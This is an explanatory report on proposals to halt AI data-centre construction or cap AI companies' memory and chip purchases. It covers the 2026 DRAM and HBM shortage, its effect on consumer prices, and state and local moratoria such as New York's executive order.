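# Limiting AI data-centre construction and hardware purchases: whether it can work, and how chips would be shared between large buyers and consumers

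## What would be limited, and why do people want it?

Proposals to limit the physical growth of artificial intelligence come in two kinds. Some would stop or cap the construction of data centres, the buildings full of networked computers on which AI systems run. Others would restrict how much memory and how many processors AI companies may buy while households and other industries face shortages. By December 2026, many American towns and counties and New York State had construction limits in force. Petitioners were still calling for purchase limits on companies, although the United States had once planned to cap the number of AI chips that whole countries could buy.

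### What an AI data centre needs

An AI data centre holds rows of servers whose main component is the accelerator, a processor for AI calculations. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known example. Companies use accelerators to train AI models and then to answer users' requests. Each accelerator has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, made of stacked DRAM chips. Phones, laptops, cars and ordinary servers also use DRAM as their working memory. According to *DRAM Deficit*, a University of Southern California page, one new AI chip requires as much memory as several powerful PCs.

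The rest of the building supplies these machines with electricity and removes their heat. Operators therefore measure a data centre's size by the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW). A typical AI-focused data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to Daly's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Data centres can also take up a lot of land. Project Jupiter, a campus in southern New Mexico that will serve Oracle and OpenAI, covers 1,400 acres, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).

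A developer needs all of this at once. Accelerators can't run without a grid connection, and a finished hall earns nothing until it has both accelerators and memory. An energy analyst at the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank, told Carolina Journal that a site must offer round-the-clock power, transmission lines, water and suitable land, and that these needs already rule out many places. A government that controls any one input therefore has some control over the whole project. But a legal limit has an effect only if it is stricter than the limits a developer already faces. For example, a law that allows a company six new data centres a year has no effect if a memory shortage already holds the company to five.

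Data centres also compete with household goods for memory. Chipmakers produce DRAM on silicon discs called wafers. A factory can start only a limited number of wafers each month, and a wafer used for HBM can't also be used for laptop memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron control over 95% of DRAM production, and the two Korean firms have been moving wafers to HBM, which is more profitable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action* (2026). Carmakers use older memory than AI servers do but depend on the same constrained supply of wafers, as The Business Times' *AI data centre boom risks roiling global carmaker supply chains* described in January 2026.

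### The policy levers

Governments have mostly limited data centres through moratoriums, which are temporary legal halts on permits, construction or grid connections. On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a pause of up to one year on permits for data centres that draw 50 MW or more. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) identifies it as the country's first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centres, the very large sites run by companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (Legal 500, 2026) notes that some local bodies instead withhold water or sewer service, or less often electricity. Local officials and their lawyers favour a temporary halt partly because they expect courts to strike down a permanent ban on a lawful use of land.

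A capacity cap limits the total power or computing capacity of data centres in a place, but allows building until the total reaches that limit. For example, a county might allow 500 MW in total and refuse any application that would exceed it.

A purchase cap is a ceiling on the hardware that one buyer, or one class of buyers, may acquire in a period. The petition *Limit RAM purchases by AI companies* (2026) proposes a simple version, which would limit how much memory AI companies could buy each fiscal quarter. The nearest government precedent is the Biden administration's plan to cap the number of AI chips that various countries could buy, which the Trump administration later unwound, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. That plan was meant to protect national security and did not address consumer prices.

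Two other measures apply to the chipmaker instead of the buyer. A set-aside requires makers to reserve a share of output for a named class of buyers. For example, a law might require each DRAM producer to keep 30% of its output for phones, PCs and cars. A priority order is one that the law requires a supplier to fill before others, so a carmaker's small memory order, if given priority, would ship before a cloud company's large one. The US government already applies a similar idea to exports. Its licensing policy for advanced AI chips includes a certification that US customers come first. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China welcomed this certification in the committee's *Letter to the Department of Commerce on DRAM Shortages and Export Licensing* (2026).

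A cap on purchases by American AI companies would free some memory, but makers could sell it to data centres in other countries rather than to laptop factories. A set-aside would require makers to reserve memory for particular buyers, but officials would then have to decide how much each industry should get.

Chipmakers already decide how to divide their supply among buyers. SEMI, the semiconductor supply chain's trade association, described the practice in a letter to four US cabinet members, *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026). Memory producers use long-term agreements (multi-year supply contracts) and "structural allocations to critical end sectors". A public rule on allocation would therefore replace or override these private arrangements.

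### Who wants the limits

Three aims lie behind the proposals: lower household bills and less local harm, cheaper consumer hardware, and slower AI development.

Residents near proposed sites want limits for local reasons, and they have had the most success turning their aims into law. Carolina Journal found that opponents in North Carolina most often cite electricity demand, water use, noise and the effect on nearby neighbourhoods. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. When Mooresville adopted a 12-month pause in November, 56 other North Carolina municipalities already had one, according to WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026).

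Some governors have followed. Hochul presented New York's pause as time to write rules that protect ratepayers, the environment, the grid and communities. Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, DCD reported. In New Mexico, legislators proposed a statewide moratorium in July and were told by colleagues that it was "dead on arrival"; by December the governor-elect, Deb Haaland, had promised to order a pause on her first day in office, KRWG reported.

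Some research supports the worry about bills. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* summarises a Cornell University study in the journal *Nature Energy*, which found that the rise in energy costs fell hardest on lower-income rural households. The article also reports an exit poll from the 2026 midterm elections in which large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed a data centre in their own community. The poll result doesn't show support for a national halt, which is a stronger position than opposing a data centre nearby.

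The demand for cheaper hardware comes mainly from people who build or upgrade their own computers. In *Limit RAM purchases by AI data centers to protect consumers*, Joshua K (2025) wrote that a memory kit had gone from about $90 to $500 in three weeks, more than many of the people he helps with their computers could afford. He proposed a limit on what AI data centres may buy. Other petitions propose different limits. *Limit ai companies from purchasing excessive memory* (2025) would restrict purchases by any single organisation, whatever its business. *Stop generative AI companies from buying up hardware* (2026) would restrict how much computing hardware generative-AI firms can buy at one time. *Limit the percentage of computer parts AI companies can buy*, a public petition to the UK Parliament, would limit AI companies to 10% of the parts available in Britain.

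These efforts are small. Joshua K's petition had 90 signatures, and the British one had 32 of the 10,000 needed for a government response. Consumers also disagree on the remedy. The young rural job-seeker who wrote *32GB DDR5 Used to Cost $90* wants more supply and competition. *Saving Gaming* argues for price controls and part-public ownership of AI companies. Cyn E wants both measures named in the title of *Stop AI operations and lower RAM prices to pre-2025 levels*.

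Industries that buy memory share the complaint and have far more influence in Washington, but they haven't asked for a cap. Nine trade associations, including those of carmakers, retailers, medical-device firms and broadband providers, signed NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026). They asked the administration to ensure that memory capacity "adequately serves all segments of the market". They mostly proposed ways to get more memory, such as expanding chip factories faster, reducing regulatory barriers and speeding up approval of products redesigned around other chips. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio came closer to asking for a priority rule. The headline of his office's press release, *Moreno Calls to Restrict Sale of Memory Chips Abroad* (2026), is about restricting foreign sales until American carmakers have full supply. In the letter below it, he makes a milder request,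 urging the Commerce Department to work with the three big makers towards that supply.

Some supporters of limits want to slow AI itself. Companies train their most capable models on large numbers of accelerators in data centres, so fewer data centres should mean slower progress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez combine this aim with the local one. Their bill would halt new AI data centres nationwide until Congress has passed safeguards on safety, workers' share of the gains, electricity prices and the environment. They first want time to legislate. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the pause as a way to "give democracy a chance to catch up".

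The sponsors also cite the 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 scientists and industry figures, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Signing that letter did not mean endorsing a halt to data-centre construction. The sponsors also quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but both heads of AI companies made their support for a slowdown conditional on other countries doing the same, which supports the case for an international treaty more than for local zoning restrictions.

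These aims can conflict. If a developer moves a data centre to the next state, residents who objected to its noise and water use get what they wanted, but the move doesn't slow AI down or free any wafers for laptops. More memory factories would please the petitioners and the carmakers but would also remove an obstacle to AI growth. If a data centre's owner pays for its own power plant, that may resolve the complaint about bills without reducing computing capacity.

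### Between the chipmaker and the household

Most consumers buy memory already installed in a phone or computer, so they rely on large device makers to buy it from the chip factories. Retail memory kits are a shrinking business. Daily Dot's *This is pricing out consumers* reported that Micron decided to retire its consumer brand, Crucial, to concentrate on "larger, strategic customers".

Some device makers can secure memory more easily than others. Computer Weekly's *Tech bros beware* quotes an analysis by the research firm IDC, which found that Apple and Samsung can secure supplies 12 to 24 months ahead through cash reserves and long-term agreements. Makers of cheap phones have thin margins and must pass at least part of the cost to buyers. Reported cuts to 2027 shipment targets follow a similar pattern. UA.News' *Samsung and Apple cut 2027 smartphone shipment targets* relays a Korea Herald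 report, based on supply-chain sources, that Apple cut its internal target by 5.6%, Samsung by 9.5%, Xiaomi by 25% and Vivo by 29%. The companies have not confirmed those figures.

Memory freed up by a purchase limit would reach households only through manufacturers, which would decide for themselves whether to lower prices, fit more memory or keep the margin. A cap on "any single organisation" would also apply to the phone makers, which are among the world's largest buyers of memory. The buyers most in need of help are probably the customers of the cheaper brands.

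### Who opposes them

Local business groups and some state legislators object that a halt drives investment away. Two Republican members of the North Carolina House, David Willis and Jeff McNeely, wrote, "If we don't build this infrastructure here, it gets built somewhere else," and named Virginia, Georgia and China as places that would gain, according to Carolina Journal. The head of the state's Chamber of Commerce added that a moratorium sends investors a message even where it blocks no particular project. The objection is a serious one about jobs and tax revenue, but it doesn't answer residents who just want the data centres built elsewhere. If construction does move, the objection counts most against those who hope that local halts will slow AI.

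In national politics the leading objection is the race with China. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag", and Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed with him. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill would partly address this objection by banning exports of American AI computing infrastructure to countries without comparable safeguards, but it would not affect the accelerators that China makes for itself. Most lawmakers of both parties rejected a moratorium in March 2026, Daly reported, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, in part by opposing the AI industry and data centres, according to Hindustan Times.

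Chipmakers object to interference in the market. The industry group SEMI warned the administration against interventions that "distort pricing or capacity decisions" and pointed to investment already under way, projecting that spending on equipment for the most advanced size of memory wafer would rise 29% in 2026, to $52 billion. SEMI's members include the three companies that profit most from the shortage, so its argument calls for caution, but high prices do pay for new factories. Those factories take years to open, however, and Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix, Samsung, Micron among semiconductor industry group lobbying against government intervention* (2026) noted that Samsung and SK Hynix have said shortages could last until 2027 or longer. In the meantime, SEMI suggested giving tax credits to people who buy electronics, which would offset some of the price for recipients but would not increase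 the supply of memory.

### What would make a limit workable

Five tests separate a workable limit from an attractive one:

- Legal authority: the body that imposes the limit must have the power to do so, and the limit must survive a challenge in court. A town controls its zoning. It has no say over whom Samsung supplies.
- Enforceability: officials must be able to detect a breach and stop it, including when a company buys through a reseller. They must also reckon with leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places that the restriction does not cover.
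- Effect on the stated aim: the comparison is with what would have happened without the limit. If New York's pause is for ratepayers, the measure of success is their bills, and the number of data centres it stops is only a means to that.
- Cost: this includes lost tax revenue and jobs, delayed services, and any chip factory that a maker decides not to build because the rule has cut its expected sales.
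- Results against alternatives: a halt that trims bills slightly is a poor choice if a contract rule would trim them more. North Carolina's House passed a bill, since stalled in the state Senate, that would require minimum payments from data centres so that utilities can't shift the cost of serving them onto households.

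## Why have memory chips and graphics cards become scarce?

Memory factories can't make enough chips for both data centres and household devices. When cloud companies offer higher prices, device makers must match them or get fewer chips than they need.

### How HBM uses up wafers

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are usually said to supply 95% of the world's DRAM, a figure that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, repeated in July 2026 in *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Their share of revenue is lower. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 37.8% of DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, or 87% together, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. A year earlier the three had 91.5%, based on the revenues in Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25*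 (2025). Most of the rest belongs to CXMT, a Chinese maker that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military, so many American buyers still have only three firms to choose from.

The number of wafers is fixed in the short run, and HBM needs more silicon than ordinary memory for the same capacity, so a shift to HBM removes more ordinary memory than it adds in HBM. A Micron engineer told the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that HBM takes roughly three times the wafer area of DDR5, the current standard for PC and server memory, and that the gap grows with each generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). TrendForce estimates three to four times the area, as reported by Sean (2026) in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*. HBM takes more space because it moves far more data per second than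 DDR5, which requires extra data paths, power lines and vertical connections.

TrendForce's estimates from June 2026 allow a worked example. It expected HBM to take 22% of the three makers' wafer starts at the end of 2026 but to provide only 9% of the memory they supply, measured in bits, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：DRAM供不應求！供應商握HBM定價主導權 估明年合約價倍數上漲* (2026). Suppose the factories start 100 wafers and get 100 units of memory from them:

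- The 22 HBM wafers yield 9 units, or about 0.41 each.
- The other 78 wafers yield 91 units, or about 1.17 each, which is 2.9 times as much.
- If makers move eight more wafers to HBM, they gain 3.3 units of HBM and lose 9.3 units of ordinary DRAM.

TrendForce expects about eight in every hundred wafers to shift away from ordinary memory between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. That shift would cut ordinary memory output by about a tenth, although better manufacturing and some new capacity should make up part of the loss.

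An accelerator with 288 GB of HBM, as some 2026 designs have, uses about as much wafer area as 864 GB of DDR5, enough for 27 of the 32 GB kits that people buy for home PCs. But cancelling an order for one accelerator wouldn't put 27 more kits in shops, because data centres also want the DDR5.

### AI also needs ordinary memory

AI servers contain general-purpose processors (CPUs) as well as accelerators, and the CPUs use ordinary DRAM. Demand for this memory has grown quickly with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026) reports findings from Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, that data centres had gone from four GPUs per CPU to two, and that each CPU socket in Nvidia's latest server rack holds 1.5 TB of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. Nvidia has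 also begun to use LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, in its AI servers. Counterpoint warned in November 2025 that this change could double server-memory prices by the end of 2026 (*Nvidia shift to smartphone-style memory could double server-memory prices by end-2026*, 2025).

*Memory Prices Soar* (2026) reports TrendForce's August estimate that HBM and server memory modules together would make up 51% of DRAM bits supplied in 2026. If HBM provides 9%, server modules take about 42%. Counting wafers instead of bits raises the combined share to nearly 60%, assuming that server modules need as much silicon per bit as other ordinary DRAM. CSIS cites estimates that data centres will consume between 50% and 70% of all memory chips made in 2026. None of these figures measures AI's share alone. Server modules also go into machines that run banks' databases and company email, while TrendForce's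 51% leaves out the phone-type memory in AI servers.

Chipmakers had moved wafers to HBM because it paid better, but by early 2026 it no longer did. Makers and buyers settle HBM prices once a year. Micron, for example, had agreed price and volume for its entire 2026 HBM supply by December 2025, according to its chief executive on an investor call (MarketBeat, 2025). Ordinary DRAM prices then rose sharply, and in the first quarter of 2026 a wafer of 64 GB server modules began to earn more than a wafer of HBM, according to TrendForce. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found HBM and DDR5 near parity in price per bit, so the figure of about five times that Tom's Hardware still gave in August looks out of date.

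Makers still have a reason to keep producing HBM, because AI servers can't run without it and each new server also needs ordinary memory, which makers sell at record prices. They also expect to charge more for HBM. In November, TrendForce forecast that the average HBM price would rise from $1.67 per gigabit to $3.70 in 2027, Sean reported.

If a purchase limit covered only high-bandwidth memory (HBM), makers could use the freed wafers for server modules and earn more from them. Households would benefit only if the limit also covered ordinary server memory, or if data centres already had all the server memory they wanted.

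### How far have prices risen?

Counterpoint put DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at just under $200 billion, up 369% on a year earlier. Shipments rose about 4% from the previous quarter, according to IT之家's account of the same research. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* compares these two growth rates, although one is annual and the other quarterly. TrendForce put quarterly revenue growth at 24.5%, which, with 4% more memory shipped, implies that the average price rose by about 20% in three months. Higher prices therefore account for most of that growth, but the figures don't show how much more memory the industry shipped than a year earlier.

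Prices rose fastest in the first half of 2026. The table shows TrendForce's estimates of contract prices, which large buyers negotiate directly with manufacturers.

| Quarter of 2026 | DRAM revenue | Change in ordinary DRAM contract price on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $97 billion (Counterpoint) | +90–95% |
| Second | $154.7 billion (TrendForce) | +58–63% |
| Third | $192.6 billion (TrendForce) | +13–18% |
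| Fourth (forecast) | no figure | +10–15% |

The first three increases compounded, so ordinary DRAM cost between 3.4 and 3.8 times as much in the third quarter as at the end of 2025. Price rises slowed after June because consumer electronics makers had reached the limit of what they could pass on to customers, according to Tom's Hardware, and not because supply had improved.

The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose more over a slightly longer period, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Fortune figures cited by TechRadar. The September price works out to $3 per gigabit, well above Counterpoint's average of $1.90 for all DRAM. On the spot market, where traders sell small lots for immediate delivery, a cheaper grade of 16-gigabit DDR5 chip averaged $24.80 on September 21, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory chips are now more expensive than compute chips*.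 The $48 price is therefore not typical of all memory. But an older 8-gigabit PC chip cost $27.50 under contract in October, or about $3.40 per gigabit, which suggests that PC makers were paying more per gigabit than the average buyer.

Retail prices rose similarly. In *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (2026), Burke, Williams and Thang of the hardware review outlet GamersNexus tracked a sample of products from September 2025 to September 2026. On average, prices rose by 363% for 32 GB DDR5 kits and by 137% for 2 TB solid-state drives. The drives use NAND flash, a different chip that keeps data when the power is off. Data centres want these chips too.

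### What happened to phones, PCs and consoles?

Memory is only one part of a finished device, so device prices have risen much less than the prices of memory kits. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* found the same Microsoft Xbox selling for $600, 33% more than a year earlier. Apple raised MacBook prices by $100 to $500 depending on the model, and the price of Amazon's Echo Dot smart speaker rose 60% to $80. Some makers also cut specifications. Motorola's latest Edge phone has half the storage of its predecessor but costs $50 more.

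TrendForce estimates that the processor, memory and storage drive now make up 68% of the parts cost of a typical $900 notebook. HP told investors in February that DRAM had reached 35% of its cost of building a PC, up from 15–18% a quarter earlier.

Smartphone shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 20% lower than a year before, making it the weakest third quarter since 2012, and Counterpoint says retail phone prices have risen by around 20% this year. PC shipments also fell by 20%, from 78.5 million to 62.7 million, according to the research firm IDC. IDC expects the average phone to sell for $581 in 2026, up 27.6%, but this overstates the increase on any given phone because the average also rises when makers drop their cheapest models.

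Even Samsung's phone business lost about 600 billion won in the third quarter because of memory costs, while the company as a whole made a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won.

### How large buyers reserve supply

Memory-chip customers used to rely on handshake deals for long-term supply. *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* cites a Citi analyst who says they now sign binding agreements of up to five years and prepay about 25% to 30% of the purchase cost, or help pay for new factories. Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer owes the money even if it no longer wants the chips.

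Memory makers have already committed much of their future output to buyers. SK Hynix has sold out of ordinary DRAM and HBM through 2029. Micron has signed 26 take-or-pay agreements, which it expects to cover more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. Among flash memory makers, Kioxia has allocated all of its 2027 capacity, and SanDisk has promised about two-thirds of its fiscal 2028 shipments to eight customers, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026*.

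Since the second quarter of 2026, some agreements have also included price ceilings. TrendForce estimated that by the fourth quarter, ceilings applied to almost half of the DRAM sold. A ceiling protects the customer that negotiated it but doesn't increase supply, so makers who want to raise prices further have to charge other customers more. This may be one reason PC chips cost more per gigabit than the average.

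The agreements also mean that if AI demand fell, cheaper memory might take longer to reach consumers. In earlier downturns, makers had to find new customers quickly, which brought prices down. A cloud company with a take-or-pay contract has to keep paying even if it doesn't take the chips, so makers would be under less pressure to find other buyers. But guaranteed sales also make it less risky for a maker to build a factory.

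### Why small buyers lose their place

In late 2025, cloud companies were receiving about 70% of the memory they ordered and device makers only 30% to 40%, according to Sims in *AI boom drives record 172% surge in DRAM prices*. TrendForce found, in research summarised by Evertiq (2026), that cloud companies cared more about secure supply than about cost, and that other customers had to accept similar prices to keep their allocations. Makers of network equipment or cheap phones can't pay those prices for long.

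Small firms have trouble getting hardware even when they order early. W5 Technologies, an Arizona company that makes defence communications equipment, ordered servers months ahead of a deadline. In late May 2026 its supplier said they were on their way, then days later diverted them to a "more important order". A W5 vice president said the manufacturer had told the firm that W5 wasn't a major corporation or a large data-centre operator. W5 bought replacements from three smaller manufacturers, which cost an extra $2,000 and required some further testing.

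Memory suppliers pulled out of their agreements with Framework, a San Francisco PC maker, after customers had already preordered machines. Framework reduced the memory in those PCs and cut their prices to match. It now changes its prices almost every month.

Firms without an allocation have to buy from brokers, where speed and ready cash matter a lot. One client of the consulting firm Seraph took five days to approve a wire transfer for a batch of Korean modules, and by then the broker had raised the price by 50%. Another client paid 40 times its budget for one component. Jolla, a Finnish phone maker, runs electrical tests on what it buys because some brokers mix used chips into batches they sell as new.

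Money alone doesn't always secure chips, however. A fund manager who spoke with Elon Musk said that Musk offered Samsung a long-term purchase commitment and then financing guarantees for new factories, and that Samsung's chairman replied both times that everyone else was offering the same. If that account is right, a rule that restricted only the largest AI buyers would leave many wealthy companies in the queue ahead of Framework.

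### Graphics cards

A consumer graphics card needs a graphics processor and its own fast memory, usually GDDR6 or the newer GDDR7. The memory comes from the same three makers and has become scarce for similar reasons. In its October forecast, which 蘇 (2026) reported in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, TrendForce attributes the growth in GDDR7 demand mainly to AI chips. Makers could produce more GDDR7 but prefer to use their most advanced lines for server DRAM. Some PC brands are again considering GDDR6 to save money, while suppliers are phasing it out.

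Nvidia sells both gaming cards and data-centre accelerators, and it could ship fewer gaming cards either because it can't get enough GDDR7 memory or because accelerators earn it more. TrendForce's memory forecast can't show which explanation is right. A purchase cap that reduced accelerator orders might free processor capacity at Nvidia's suppliers, but gamers would see more cards only if GDDR7 was also available.

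When Micron retired its Crucial brand, shoppers lost a well-known seller of memory kits and storage drives. The closure did not affect graphics cards, and it did not by itself reduce the world's supply of DRAM.

### How much of the rise is due to AI?

AI wasn't the only trigger. Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* traced the start of the increase to early 2025, when makers began to discontinue DDR4 and its phone equivalent, LPDDR4. The order of retail price rises supports this, as Sims reported that DDR4 began to climb between July and September 2025 and DDR5 followed only in October. Makers would have replaced DDR4 at some point without AI, but the changeover reduced supply just as data centres were buying more.

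Stockpiling has also pushed up some prices. In spring 2026, DDR5 spot prices fell by nearly 30% in a month, partly because distributors sold memory they had hoarded, according to Kundu (2026), in *DDR5 prices drop nearly 30%*. Yet TrendForce expected contract prices, which apply to most sales, to rise by about 60% in the same quarter. Hoarding by distributors can therefore explain swings in retail prices, such as those on Amazon, much better than it explains the contract prices that PC makers such as Dell pay. PC makers have also been buying ahead because they expect tight supply in 2027. Chipmakers had little stock to hold back. TrendForce described their inventories as almost depleted in November 2025 and at historic lows in the second quarter of 2026.

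The role of market concentration is harder to judge. The three makers' share of revenue fell in the year prices soared, so a sudden increase in concentration can't be the cause. But Micron's gross margin reached 86.8% in its latest fiscal quarter, and TechInsights expects the three firms' free cash flow from DRAM in 2026 to exceed their total for the previous decade by about 65%. Profits this high could come from a real shortage or from the firms' reluctance to increase supply.

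Some evidence suggests that manufacturers are holding back supply. In October, Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that manufacturers were restricting shipments and that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. This is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast that total shipments would keep growing in the fourth quarter. Both could be true if the cuts fall on customers outside the big server contracts.

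The strongest evidence that AI is the main cause is that memory prices kept rising while phone and PC shipments fell by a fifth, so consumers can't be driving the increase. TrendForce attributed the third quarter's contract price rises mainly to North American cloud companies, which ordered more server modules after completing their long-term agreements. The end of DDR4 probably started the shortage, but AI demand spread it to every kind of DRAM and has kept it going. The available figures don't support a precise percentage for each cause.

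### When will new factories open?

Micron expects its first new Idaho factory to produce wafers from mid-2027. Most of the other large projects will start later. Counterpoint expects the main new factories to begin production in 2028, and estimates that the industry's DRAM capacity will be 50% larger by then than in 2026. Most new flash-memory capacity will not be available until 2029 or later.

Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by several years. SK Hynix says it will last through 2030. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School notes that memory booms have always ended when new supply arrived, and he expects new supply in late 2027 or 2028. The makers' forecasts deserve some skepticism, because customers who expect years of shortage are more willing to sign five-year contracts. Delivery times have improved slightly. According to TrendForce figures in ASCII.jp's *メモリ不足まだ続く DRAM納期短縮も、供給は「非常に逼迫」*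 (2026), DRAM took 19 weeks to arrive in early November, a week less than before, compared with about eight weeks in a balanced market.

New capacity may also reach data centres first. TrendForce expects the combined supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by 27% in 2027 but warns that PC memory supply could fall as makers move more capacity to servers, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

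## What do data-centre moratoria stop?

Most American moratoriums stop officials from approving new data centres but let builders finish those already under construction. The main exception, a federal bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez, would also stop construction in progress, but Congress has not passed it.

### Permits, grid connections and building work

A developer usually needs local zoning approval and state environmental permits before it can build, and a grid connection before it can run the servers. The effect of a moratorium depends on which of these the government withholds.

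A halt on new permits affects early-stage projects. Developers that already hold their permits can normally continue, and National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that state law often protects approved projects from later restrictions.

A halt on grid connections can hold up a project that has all its permits, but it doesn't stop a data centre that generates all its own electricity. An on-site gas plant still needs an air permit (Thomas 2026, *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*), so a state that pauses both permits and connections can stop these projects too.

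A halt on construction would stop much more building than a pause on permits. At Stargate Michigan, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI, builders started the first building in May 2026, the second in June and the third in October, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), which draws on satellite images. A permit pause in November would probably have stopped none of the three, whereas a halt on construction would have stopped them all. Either measure might have stopped a fourth building that had no permit yet.

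Cleanview counted 58 gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW each) of data-centre capacity under construction nationwide in November, nearly as much as the 65 GW already operating. Almost none of the state and local measures affect this construction.

### New York's order and New York's Act

New York has one moratorium in force and a stricter one that the governor has yet to sign or veto.

The stricter measure is the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which the legislature passed on June 4, 2026. For one year, it would halt state permits for new data centres with a peak demand of 20 MW or more, according to Davis Polk's law-firm briefing *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Its lasting rules would include a separate class of electricity service for large data centres, energy-efficiency goals and benefits for host communities, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop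 Permanent Regulation*.

The measure in force, Governor Hochul's Executive Order 62 of July 14, requires New York's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing certain discretionary permits for building or expanding data centres of 50 MW or more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) gives wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits as examples. The freeze covers applications that were incomplete on July 14 and any filed later. The order does not stop projects that need none of the frozen permits.

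New York's one-year moratorium on large data centres exempts those designed for manufacturing, research, education or health care, according to Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026). The article describes the order's targets as sites that provide storage, cloud computing or content delivery to third parties around the clock, so it is unclear whether the order covers a building where a company only trains its own AI models.

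The order has no fixed end date, as the law firm Anderson Kill stresses, although officials call it a one-year moratorium. It ends when the state's Department of Public Service submits a final environmental impact statement and its findings, which are due within 12 months. Permits can resume early if the department finishes early, but they could stay frozen beyond July 2027 if it misses its deadline.

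Lowering the threshold from 50 MW to 20 MW would bring in some smaller projects but little extra capacity. Getlen (2026), in *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, cites Cleanview's July count of 25 planned data centres in New York with a combined 9,797 MW, an average of 392 MW each. The Act's permanent rules would change more than a lower threshold would.

Hochul could still sign the Act, although some accounts describe the order as a replacement for it. Mondaq, for instance, says she signed the order "instead of signing the bill". But the legislature had not yet sent her the bill in July, and her officials said they needed time to work through it with lawmakers, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026)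 reports that she has until the end of the year to decide and that tech firms strongly oppose the bill. On December 2 the bill was on its way to her desk, and many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026).

### Texas, Oregon and Virginia

Texas paused grid connections and permits for data centres in 2026, but only the pause on connections remains. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, has approved no new large data-centre connections since August. It is waiting for its own audit report, due by December 10, and for a meeting of the state's utility regulator on December 17. The environmental regulator stopped issuing data-centre permits in September and resumed on November 17 at the request of Governor Greg Abbott, who had lost his bid for re-election two weeks earlier.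 These dates come from *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), an analysis by the research firm Rystad Energy.

Since Abbott's decision, developers whose data centres will stay off the grid entirely can again apply for permits and build for now, because they don't need ERCOT's approval. Those who plan to combine their own power plant with a grid connection still have to wait for the connection. Rystad Energy estimates that these two kinds of data centre will together make up about half of the planned capacity in Texas.

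Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium from January 19 until the legislature, whose session ends on May 31, passes protections. That leaves developers about nine weeks between the two pauses and gives some of them a reason to apply early for stormwater permits, which would let them clear land before the second begins.

Oregon Governor Kotek asked for a pause on permits after a ban on projects involving state land, and DCD called the result a "de facto" moratorium. A governor can make such a request faster than a legislature can pass a law, but she or her successor can withdraw it just as quickly.

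Virginia has no statewide halt. In October a state senator proposed a three-year one, DCD reported, and it was still a proposal in December. Virginia has more data centres than any other state, so the proposal would affect a much larger industry than New York's order does. *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026) reports that Prince William County moved in September to end "by-right" development, which lets developers build wherever the zoning allows without special approval.

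### Other state bills

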